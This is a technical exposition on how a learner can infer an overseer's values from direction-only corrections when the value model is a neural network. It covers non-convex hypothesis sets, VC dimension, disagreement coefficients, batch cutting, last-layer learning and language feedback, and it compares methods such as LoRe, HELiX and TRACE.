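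The two regions are mirror images, so their joint center of gravity is (0, 0). The product there is 0, which the correction has ruled out. If the learner guessed this point anyway, the arm would not swing out at all. Another outward push would then imply only that the product is at least 0, which removes nothing from either region. The center would stay at (0, 0), and the learner would repeat the same plan however often the overseer corrected it.

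The designer could allow only positive parameters, which would leave a single convex region. But if the overseer had pushed inward instead, the product would have to be at most 1, and the hypothesis set would not be convex. The points (3, 0.2) and (0.2, 3) both satisfy this limit, but their midpoint, (1.6, 1.6), has a product of 2.56.

*A general functional version of Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) describes an extension of Grünbaum's theorem to sets that need not be convex, provided that the volumes of their parallel slices satisfy a concavity condition. The two separate regions fail this condition because their slices along lines of constant w₁ + w₂ are empty when the sum is between −2 and 2, but not on either side of that range.

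Without convexity, the learner also loses the warning sign that the true values lie outside the initial box, because the straight lines in Xie and colleagues' proof can pass through parameters that the corrections have ruled out.

### A curved boundary through the guess

The boundary still runs through the learner's current guess, because any smooth value model has zero gradient at its best plan. In the example, the curve w₁w₂ = 1 passes through the guess (1, 1).

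But a curved boundary can run through the middle of a set and remove almost none of it. Suppose the designer squares the parameters to keep the model from preferring inward swings, so the best swing is w₁² + w₂². If the learner guesses (0.1, 0), close to the center of the square, the arm swings out 0.01 cm. An outward push then rules out only a disc with a radius of 0.1, which is 0.05% of the square. An inward push would rule out the other 99.95%. Grunbaum's weaker guarantee for sets that aren't convex also assumes a flat cut, so it doesn't apply here.

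The value function may also have a nonzero gradient at the plan. Xie and colleagues, who used neural network value models in their work on comparisons, planned each movement using up to 1,024 random variations. A plan found this way is only approximately the best, so the boundary from a direction-only correction could fail to pass through the guess. Their networks used ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. These units put kinks in the value function, and the best plan can sit at a kink, like the top of a tent. Any push to the plan then lowers its value under the guess, so a valid correction rules out the guess and some of the parameters around it.

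### Straightening the cut

A learner could try to restore flat cuts by replacing each curve with its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the guess. The tangent to w₁w₂ = 1 at (1, 1) is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. After an inward push, the learner would keep only the parameter pairs whose sum is at most 2.

Cutting along the tangent can discard the true parameters. If they are (3, 0.2), their product is 0.6, which is consistent with the correction, but their sum is 3.2, so the cut discards them. The cut discards 47% of the positive parameters in the square that are consistent with the correction.

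In this example the mistake does no harm, because the learner keeps other parameters with the same product, such as (1, 0.6), which give exactly the same behavior. Larger networks may have no such substitute, because one parameter can affect several aspects of behavior.

Suppose w₁ is also the best height, in centimeters, for the arm to lift the cup, while the best swing is still w₁w₂. An overseer with true parameters of (3, 0.2) wants a height of 3 cm and a swing of 0.6 cm, and no other pair of parameters gives both. The learner guesses (1, 1), and the overseer nudges the swing inward. The correction is valid, but cutting along the tangent removes (3, 0.2), the only parameters that represent what this overseer wants.

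After an outward push, the tangent would keep parameters that add up to at least 2. With positive parameters this is safe, since two positive numbers with a product of at least 1 add up to at least 2. The learner would keep some wrong parameters, such as (3, 0.2), without discarding any that fit the correction. Whether a tangent is safe therefore depends on which way the boundary bends. In a network with many parameters, the same boundary can bend one way in some directions and the other way in others.

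### No practical way to find the middle

The program that finds the largest inscribed ellipsoid needs a flat boundary for every correction. The random walks that estimate the center of gravity also depend on the set being convex. In the example, a walk that starts among the positive parameters and takes small steps can't cross the gap to the negative ones, so its average misses half of the set.

Even finding one set of parameters that agrees with every correction is NP-hard in the worst case, including for some very small networks. In practice, training often finds one, but it doesn't show where the middle of the hypothesis set is.

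### Many copies of the same values

The mirror-image regions in the example are typical of neural networks. Hidden units are the units between a network's input and output. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output. The networks in Xie and colleagues' comparison experiments had three hidden layers of 256 units each, and these units can be arranged within their layers in about 10¹⁵²⁰ ways without changing the output.

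Some networks have further symmetries. If a hidden unit applies an S-shaped function that is symmetric around zero, reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing parameters leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't hold for a ReLU unit, but doubling its incoming parameters and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the output.

A correction constrains only the network's output, so it either keeps all of these copies or rules them all out. If the initial box has the same limits for every unit in a layer, swapping any two of those units leaves the hypothesis set unchanged. The swap must also leave the set's center of gravity unchanged, so all the units in each layer are identical there. A layer of 256 identical units can do no more than a single unit. If the copies also include sign flips and the box is centered on zero, every parameter entering or leaving a hidden unit is zero at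 the center of gravity. The network's output then doesn't depend on its input, whatever the overseer's corrections were.

The designer can remove the extra copies, for example by requiring the units in each layer to be in order of their first parameter. This is like allowing only positive parameters in the small example. Removing the copies leaves fewer regions, but they can still have dents.

### Volume depends on how the model is written

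In the swing example, only the product of the two parameters affects behavior. The designer could therefore replace them with a single parameter, p, between −16 and 16. The robot's possible behaviors would be exactly the same, but the volumes would not:

| Best swing | Share of the square for w₁ and w₂ | Share of the interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 cm | 24% | 6% |
| At least 1 cm | 38% | 47% |
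| At least 8 cm | 8% | 25% |

A correction that rules out every swing below 1 cm removes 62% of the volume in one version and 53% in the other, although the learner learns the same thing about the overseer in both. Changing a feature's units in a weighted sum stretches the whole set evenly, so each correction still removes the same share of the volume. Multiplying parameters together stretches some parts of the set more than others, so the share can change.

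The volume can also stay large after the learner has nothing left to learn. Suppose the value is w₂ times the output of a ReLU unit whose input is w₁x, and x is never negative. Whenever w₁ is negative, the unit outputs zero, so the value is zero for every x. If the overseer doesn't care about x, no valid correction can remove the half of the square where w₁ is negative, even though all the parameters in it represent the same values.

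### From parameters to functions

These problems disappear if the learner keeps a set of value functions instead of a set of parameters. A value function assigns a value to every behavior, so two networks that assign the same values represent the same function. A direction-only correction implies that the value rises along the push. If it rises under two functions, it also rises under their average. The set of functions that satisfy every correction is therefore convex, and each cut is flat. In the swing example, the parameters (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give the function 4x. Averaging the two functions still gives 4x, but averaging the parameters gives zero.

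Representing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a network with twice as many units, so the functions that a network of fixed size can represent don't generally form a convex set. If the learner instead allows every possible function, the set may have infinitely many dimensions, and the volume guarantee then gives no finite limit.

Even a finite version is impractical. Suppose 20 yes-or-no properties describe everything a robot might do, which makes about a million possible behaviors. A value function is then a list of about a million numbers, one for each behavior. If the ratio of the initial range to the tolerance is still 50, the center-of-gravity limit is about nine million corrections. The limit is so high because the functions in this set don't have to give similar behaviors similar values.

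### VC dimension

Learning theorists measure a class of models by the answers the models can give rather than by the number of parameters. The best-known measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For comparisons, it is the size of the largest set of pairs of behaviors for which the models can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The swing example has two parameters but a VC dimension of 1. Someone prefers a 3 cm swing to a 1 cm swing if their ideal is above 2 cm, and prefers 2 cm to 0 cm if it is above 1 cm. Nobody in this model can prefer 3 cm to 1 cm and also prefer 0 cm to 2 cm, and for any other two pairs, at least one combination of preferences is also impossible. For a weighted sum of d features that can vary independently, the VC dimension is d.

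The VC dimension, v, limits how many randomly chosen comparisons a learner needs. To predict the overseer's answers with an error rate of at most ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

(1/ε) × (v × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

comparisons, provided that some model in the class matches every answer and the learner finds one that fits the data. The guarantee covers only new comparisons from the same source. The learned model could still be wrong about behaviors that rarely appear there, including ones that the robot plans because the model overrates them.

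Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers. The networks of Xie and colleagues have more than 131,000 parameters and four layers of connections, so this product is over half a million. At an error rate of 10%, the formula would require millions of comparisons. The networks learned useful rewards from far fewer, so the formula is a poor guide to how many comparisons a network needs in practice.

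### The disagreement coefficient

A learner that chooses its questions can skip any comparison on which all the remaining hypotheses agree. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how much this helps. It is

ζ = the largest value, over all ρ > 0, of (share of comparisons in dispute) ÷ ρ,

where a comparison is in dispute if any two hypotheses with an error rate of at most ρ answer it differently.

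In the swing example, ζ is at most 2. Hypotheses with an error rate of at most 1% put the ideal swing slightly too high or slightly too low. Each of these two groups, taken as a whole, gives wrong answers on at most 1% of comparisons, so the two groups together cover at most 2%. At the other extreme, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely comparisons and the model can change its answer to any one without affecting the rest. A hypothesis with a single wrong answer has an error rate of 0.1%, but every comparison is answered wrongly by one such hypothesis, so ζ is 1,000. Choosing which questions to ask then barely reduces the number needed, because each answer settles only one comparison.

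Xie and colleagues prove that if the overseer makes no mistakes, their learner needs at most on the order of

ζ × (v × log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε)

comparisons. The learner asks about a batch of comparisons from those still in dispute. If the batch is large enough, every hypothesis that survives it is wrong on at most 1/(2ζ) of the disputed comparisons. The survivors are then so close to the truth that, by the definition of ζ, they dispute at most half as many comparisons as before. Ten batches therefore reduce the share in dispute about a thousandfold. This share does the job that volume does for weighted sums, and it doesn't change if the designer rewrites the model with different parameters.

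The formula grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, but this helps only if the coefficient ζ is small. Xie and colleagues assume that the VC dimension is finite and give no value of ζ for their networks. The coefficient depends on the overseer's true values and on which comparisons are common, so network size doesn't determine it.

### The alignment dimension

The VC dimension can overstate how much a learner has to know, because many of the answers it counts may not affect what the system does. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) proposed a measure that counts only differences that matter for choosing a good response.

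In their setting, a system such as a language model generates *k* candidate responses to each prompt. Every response is either good or bad, and each candidate has at least some fixed chance of being good. The learner sees *m* prompts with all the good candidates marked, then has to pick a good candidate for a new prompt. The class of possible reward functions has an alignment dimension of at least *a* if there are *a* pairs of responses, each with two responses to the same prompt, for which every way of choosing one response per pair matches some reward function in the class. A reward function matches a choice if it rates all the chosen responses good and all the others in the pairs bad.

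Suppose a robot can carry a cup by a wide route or a narrow one. The wide route is acceptable in every kitchen, while the narrow one is acceptable only in some kitchens, with no pattern to which. If there are infinitely many kitchens, the VC dimension is infinite, since learning about one kitchen never helps with the next. But the alignment dimension is zero, because the wide route is acceptable under every reward function in the class. The robot can therefore choose an acceptable route without any training data, as long as at least one candidate is good. It takes the wide route whenever that is a candidate, and otherwise takes the narrow route, which must then be the good one.

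A learner that first fits a reward function and then picks the highest-rated candidate can fail at this easy task. In a new kitchen, a reward function that fits all the data may wrongly rate the narrow route as good as the wide one, so the robot may choose the narrow route.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of reward functions is learnable in this setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. With enough candidates per prompt, the number of training prompts their method needs is on the order of

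(k²/ε) × (a + log(1/δ)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. In the other direction, if a is more than 4mk², then for any learning method there is a case in which it has at least a 2/7 chance of ending up with an error rate of 1/8 or more.

The paper that defines the alignment dimension gives no figure for neural networks, but the definition implies an upper limit. If a class of reward functions can produce every pattern of choices across n pairs of responses, it can also produce every pattern of good and bad ratings across the first response in each pair. The alignment dimension therefore can't exceed the VC dimension of the reward functions. The VC dimension is finite for any ReLU network of fixed size that rates a response good when its output passes a threshold, so the alignment dimension is finite too, and it may be much smaller.

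The theorem applies to good-or-bad ratings of randomly generated responses, and it assumes the true reward function belongs to the class. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the problems of learning from preferences and of learners that choose their own questions. The alignment dimension therefore doesn't yet provide a bound on the number of direction-only corrections a network would need.

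## Methods that keep cutting when the value model is learned

When the value model is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, the cuts that corrections make through the set of hypotheses are no longer flat, but a learner can still discard value models that conflict with a correction. It can check a small sample of the remaining networks instead of looking for the middle of the set. It can freeze most of the network and learn only the last layer of weights. Or it can rewrite a small network so that the cuts are flat again.

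### Sampling the networks that survive

Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, the method that Xie and colleagues developed for comparisons, never computes a center. It keeps an ensemble of 16 networks, random at first, and treats them as a sample of the hypothesis set. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot plans motions that score highest under the average of the 16 networks' outputs. The learner pairs a segment of a new motion with a segment of an earlier one.
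2. Each network picks the better segment. The learner shows the pair to the overseer only if at least 5 of the 16 networks disagree with the majority.
3. Once the overseer has judged ten pairs, each network gets one vote for every judgment it agrees with. If the learner trusts every answer, a network needs ten votes to survive. If the learner allows for 30% false answers, seven votes are enough.
4. The learner retrains the networks to get enough votes in this batch and in all earlier ones. It throws out any that still fall short and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others.

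A vote count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. The learner therefore trains on a smoothed version, then checks the exact count.

Averaging the networks' outputs instead of their parameters avoids the problem of the mirror-image regions. If the learner treats every answer as correct, the average is also consistent with all the overseer's answers.

The vote count keeps θ* in the set as long as at most three answers in each batch of ten are false, because θ* agrees with every true answer and so gets at least seven votes. However, each batch removes less of the set, because the learner also keeps other networks that conflict with up to three answers.

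This protection depends on the number of false answers in each batch, not on the average error rate. Suppose an overseer errs 10% of the time at random and the learner tolerates up to three false answers in each batch of ten. About 1.3% of batches will contain four or more, so θ* has a 36% chance of surviving 80 batches. If the overseer errs 30% of the time at random, 35% of batches will exceed the limit.

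The bound on the number of comparisons, which depends on the disagreement coefficient ζ and the VC dimension v, is harder to apply. It assumes that some network in the initial set ranks every pair as the overseer would. The proof also requires a batch size on the order of ζ × v × log ζ. Reaching an error rate of 1% takes about six batches, but v may be in the hundreds of thousands, so each batch would be enormous. The experiments used dozens of batches of ten, so the bound doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover false answers. For those, Xie and colleagues prove that θ* stays in the set, but not how fast the set shrinks around it.

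### How well the sampled networks worked

Xie and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that fits networks to the same kind of comparisons using a logistic model of choice. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and the researchers flipped a set share of its answers in each batch. The table gives average scores over five runs on three simulated tasks, where higher is better:

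| Task | Planning with the true reward | No false answers: batch cutting | No false answers: standard method | 30% false: batch cutting | 30% false: standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | 149 | 138 | 143 | 111 | 43 |
| Walking | 473 | 459 | 444 | 417 | 277 |
| Getting a humanoid to stand up | 210 | 135 | 107 | 107 | 69 |

With no false answers, the two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks. When 30% of the answers were false, the standard method lost most of its score on the pole task, while batch cutting lost about 20%. On the walking task, the standard method lost more than a third of its score and batch cutting lost about 9%.

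The test favored batch cutting in two ways. Its tolerance matched the true share of false answers, which a designer would not normally know, and it used 16 networks while the standard method used only 3. But a further test on the walking task suggests that the vote count was important. With 20% false answers, batch cutting did much worse when the researchers set its tolerance to zero, and about as well as before when they set it to 30%. As with the probabilistic learners, overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it.

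The method needs many answers. On the walking task, it used 800 comparisons when all the answers were true and 1,200 when 20% were false. In the tests with people, the learners that used weighted sums needed fewer than 20 corrections on average, but the tasks were simpler.

The learner also no longer has a reliable measure of how much uncertainty remains. Sixteen networks with more than 131,000 parameters each are a tiny sample of the surviving networks, and training tends to find networks close to where it started. All 16 may rank a pair the same way when other surviving networks would rank it differently, and the learner would then never query that pair.

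Xie and colleagues' experiments involved no people, but the vote count could use human corrections. It needs only a yes-or-no test for each network, such as whether the value rises along a person's push. That person would have to see which way to improve a motion. It is unknown how often they would be wrong, or whether their errors would be spread evenly over the batches.

### Learning only the last layer

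The last layer of a network usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If a designer trains the network in advance and freezes everything before the last layer, those outputs become fixed features, and the overseer's feedback changes only the weights on them. The cuts are then flat, the hypothesis set is convex, and Grunbaum's theorem applies again.

Central cuts don't automatically return, at least for systems that write text. A robot can change its plan by a tiny amount, but a written response changes by whole words. The learner therefore usually gets comparisons between responses, and the boundary set by each comparison need not pass through the learner's guess.

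The number of weights determines whether this approach is practical. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, started from a reward model that represents each response to a prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers. Learning a separate weight for each number would take far more feedback than learning ten weights, if we use the earlier formulas with the same ratio of 50 between the initial range and the tolerance:

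| Weights | Center of gravity, at most | Inscribed ellipsoid, published formula | Fewest yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 372 | 57 |
| 4,096 | 34,900 | 65.6 million | 23,100 |

At one correction a minute, even the center of gravity method would take one person 582 hours for 4,096 weights. For ten weights, it would take less than an hour and a half.

LoRe uses other people's answers to reduce the number of weights it must learn for a new person from thousands to a few. It assumes that each person's values are a mixture of the same few reward functions, each of which is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. It first learns these shared functions from many people's comparisons, along with each person's mixture. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and learns only the mixture. Bose and colleagues considered between 2 and 50 shared functions and chose the number that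 worked best on held-out data.

LoRe was tested on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. It learned the shared functions from 643 people, then was given about four comparisons from each of 643 others and predicted their other choices with 71% accuracy. A single reward model for everyone, built on the same 4,096 numbers, reached 61%.

Four yes-or-no answers can sort people into at most 16 groups, so LoRe cannot have learned the new people's mixtures in any detail. Most of its information about them must have come from the shared functions. The advantage was smaller on another dataset, in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. LoRe and the single model both learned from 150 comparisons for each earlier worker. With 50 comparisons from each new worker, LoRe reached about 67% accuracy and the single model 64%.

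Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues use nearly the same design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), but they also train the network that produces the features. The features are frozen by the time a new person arrives, so finding that person's weights is a convex problem. They use the logistic model of choice, which keeps the probability distribution over the weights log-concave even when some answers are false.

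The test of this design used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible combinations of tastes. The learner didn't know the properties and had to find useful features itself. After ten comparisons from a new simulated person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 combinations, so no learner could have identified everyone's tastes exactly. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

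The method needs fewer comparisons from one person because other people have already supplied many, and the features in this experiment came from a training set of about 60,000. Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that does not go to zero however many comparisons the designer collects from the same people. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when they come from as many people as possible.

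### Errors that new weights cannot fix

If the frozen features leave something out, such as the tilt of the cup, feedback about their weights cannot add it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits which reward functions a robot can learn.

Barreto and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a standard reward model, trained without information about who gave each answer. When they froze its features and learned new last-layer weights for each simulated person, the results were no better than using the same model for everyone. Features trained with information about who gave each answer did help, even with the same number of comparisons from the new person.

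A plausible explanation is that disagreements cancel out. If half of the people prefer long responses and the other half prefer short ones, length doesn't help the model predict a choice unless it knows whose choice it is. Training then doesn't push the network to represent length, so a later user who cares about length has no weight to adjust. An existing reward model may therefore lack the features needed to adapt it to one overseer, because those may be the features on which earlier raters disagreed.

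*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses no preset features and learns the reward directly from a person's feedback. The robot is no longer limited to rewards that preset features can express, but the cuts are again curved and the sets nonconvex.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps the weighted sum and tries to use the person's time better. The features can come from a designer, a trained network or a language model that reads a description of the task. The robot looks for features that the person's teaching has left underspecified and asks about those. This could shorten a long, thin hypothesis set, because the questions target the directions in which the set is still long. The questions cannot reveal a feature that is missing from the robot's list.

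Once a system has found the right weights, it also has to act on them. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, studied language models that accept a stated trade-off between helpfulness and length. They call this trade-off a direction, but it is a complete set of weights, not a correction. The models followed unusual trade-offs less well than common ones because few training examples had covered them. Mao and colleagues instead asked the model for several nearby trade-offs and kept the response that scored best under the one the user wanted. On unusual trade-offs, this beat repeated attempts at the exact request in up to 69% of comparisons. An overseer whose values are rare may therefore keep seeing poor behavior, and keep correcting it, even after the learner has found the right weights.

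### Fixing which units are on

If the early layers are frozen, corrections cannot change them. *Active Learning of Deep Neural Networks via Gradient-Free Cutting Planes* (Zhang, Zhang and Pilanci, 2024) presents a way to apply flat cuts to the whole network, provided that the network uses ReLU units and the learner knows in advance which examples it may have to judge.

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, giving zero. Take a network with a single unit and the formula

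value = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x),

and suppose there are only two examples, x = 2 and x = −1. If w₁ is positive, the unit is on for the first example and off for the second. Such a list of on and off states is an activation pattern.

As long as this pattern holds, the value of the first example is 2w₁w₂. An answer that puts this value at 1 or more implies that w₁w₂ is at least 1/2, a condition whose boundary is curved in the two parameters. Only their product matters here, so the learner can replace it with a single weight, p. The condition becomes p ≥ 1/2, which has a flat boundary. A second weight covers the other pattern, in which w₁ is negative and the unit is on only for x = −1.

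Zhang and colleagues do this for every on/off pattern that a unit could produce on the given examples. Each pattern gets two lists of weights, one for units that raise the output and one for units that lower it. Extra inequalities ensure that each list of weights would switch the unit on and off in that pattern. These inequalities are also linear, so the hypothesis set for all the weights together is convex. If the original network has at least twice as many hidden units as there are patterns, it can fit the examples if and only if the rewritten one can.

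This restores the standard guarantee. The learner guesses the center of gravity and asks for an example's label. If the guess gets the label wrong, the cut leaves less than 63.2% of the set (the paper's preliminaries mistakenly give 63% as the share removed). If the guess is right, there is no cut. Louche and Ralaivola (2015), in *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning*, had used the same procedure for linear models. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first of its kind for deep networks, although Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, had already bounded the number of labels that such learners need.

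The price is a huge number of weights. In their largest test, Zhang and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative, using 2,560 numbers from a language model to represent each review. Twenty such reviews can produce more than a million activation patterns if no review's numbers are a weighted sum of the others'. The researchers used a random sample of 500 patterns, which still gives

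2 × 500 × 2,560 = 2.56 million weights.

With the usual ratio of 50, the center-of-gravity formula allows about 22 million cuts. With only about 15 labeled reviews, the method still did better than a linear model and better than ordinary training of the same kind of network. As with the robots that succeeded before the learner knew their weights, many different weights must have classified the reviews well. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the result. It also doesn't strictly apply, because the program used the analytic center, and a cut there isn't certain to remove a fixed share of the remaining region.

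The other tests were small. One used 100 points on two intertwined spirals, and the learner had to work out which spiral each point belonged to. After 20 questions, the rewritten network with one hidden layer classified every point correctly, including the 20 held out for testing. A version with two hidden layers, but far fewer units, classified 60% of the held-out points correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their software is too slow for large problems.

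Nobody has used this method to learn values from corrections, and its fixed list of examples would be an obstacle because a robot plans a new motion after every correction. Each motion is a new example with its own on and off states. The learner would have to keep adding weights, so the hypothesis set would gain dimensions while the corrections were meant to shrink it. Choosing from a fixed library of motions would avoid this, but the robot could then never do better than the best motion in the library.

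Researchers still rely on approximate cuts for networks of practical size. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) replaces each curved constraint with its tangent to adjust networks with up to about 180,000 parameters. According to the paper, no known method is both fast enough at this scale and guaranteed to satisfy the original constraints. As described earlier, a tangent cut can also remove the true parameters even when the correction is valid.

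### Telling a language model "shorter" or "more cautious"

People correct language models mostly by typing. Typed corrections such as "shorter" and "more cautious" are direction-only, but they name the feature that should change. This gives them an advantage over pushing a robot arm, which can change several features at once.

For a feature as simple as length, this can work like the guessing game with one weight. If the ideal length is somewhere between 0 and 800 words, a model that always tries the midpoint needs six replies of "shorter" or "longer" to narrow the range to 12.5 words. "More cautious" is harder to interpret because it could mean adding warnings, leaving out a risky suggestion or declining to answer, and the model has to guess which the person meant.

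Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, tested whether language models can use this kind of feedback. They call "this coffee is too hot for me" directional and "the temperature is not quite right" non-directional, since the second identifies the feature but not which way to change it. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to find the two numbers that minimize a hidden function. The non-directional feedback was which of the two numbers to change, and the directional feedback was the function's gradient. The models did especially well with directional feedback.

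However, a gradient gives both a direction and the steepness of the function, which can help a model decide how far to move. The experiment therefore shows that knowing which way to go is useful, but not how well the models would have done with direction alone. The models are also several generations old.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a cutting-plane theory for language. Its hypotheses are descriptions in words, such as "the user enjoys fantasy movies". A checking procedure, which can be a language model, decides whether each hypothesis is consistent with what the person said about an action, and the learner drops hypotheses that fit the feedback badly. Instead of half-spaces and volume, the theory uses the transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which the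 feedback on earlier actions always leaves the value of the next one in doubt.

They calculate it for a problem with a hidden solution of L steps, where each step has S options. The last column gives the size of each expression, ignoring constants, for five steps with ten options each:

| Feedback | Dimension grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
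| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

Xu and colleagues don't include direction-only feedback, but it can be compared with the types they do include. If the options at each step are ordered numbers and the overseer says, for example, "the second step is too high", the learner can halve the remaining options with each try. It therefore needs at most four tries per step, or 20 in total. That is more than it would need if the overseer supplied the right number, but less than half of the 50 for feedback that only locates the mistake. With 1,000 options per step, direction-only feedback would take at most 50 tries, compared with about 5,000 for feedback that only locates the mistake.

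The theory makes three main assumptions. The learner must be able to tell how good an action would be if a given hypothesis were true. The checking procedure must work. No other hypothesis can fit the feedback better on average than the true one, though the feedback can contain errors. Under these conditions, the total value lost by the algorithm, HELiX, grows at most on the order of T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, where T is the number of rounds. Halving the average loss per round may therefore take 16 times as many rounds. The best guarantees for weighted sums are far stronger, because the total loss grows with log T or not at all.

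In practice, HELiX has a language model propose several hypotheses and check them against each other. HELiX did better than standard prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, games where the feedback concerns a hidden board.

A false correction, or a misreading of a true one, can also mislead this kind of learner. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, published in October 2026, describes a system called TRACE that guards against both. TRACE extracts a possible constraint from each piece of feedback and tests it before using it to rule anything out. On a movie recommendation task, the paper reports a success rate of 73% when TRACE could try 20 outputs and 86% when it could try 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48%. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the extracted constraints, TRACE also held up better than a system that accepted every constraint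 immediately, as long as TRACE could reliably detect the false ones.

The hidden targets in these experiments were numbers, game boards, codes and lists of requirements, so a program could check whether the model had found them. A person who types "more cautious" may not have a fixed target in mind, and may want a different amount of caution in the next conversation. None of the experiments tested whether a model could sensibly apply what it had learned from such a correction to an unfamiliar request.
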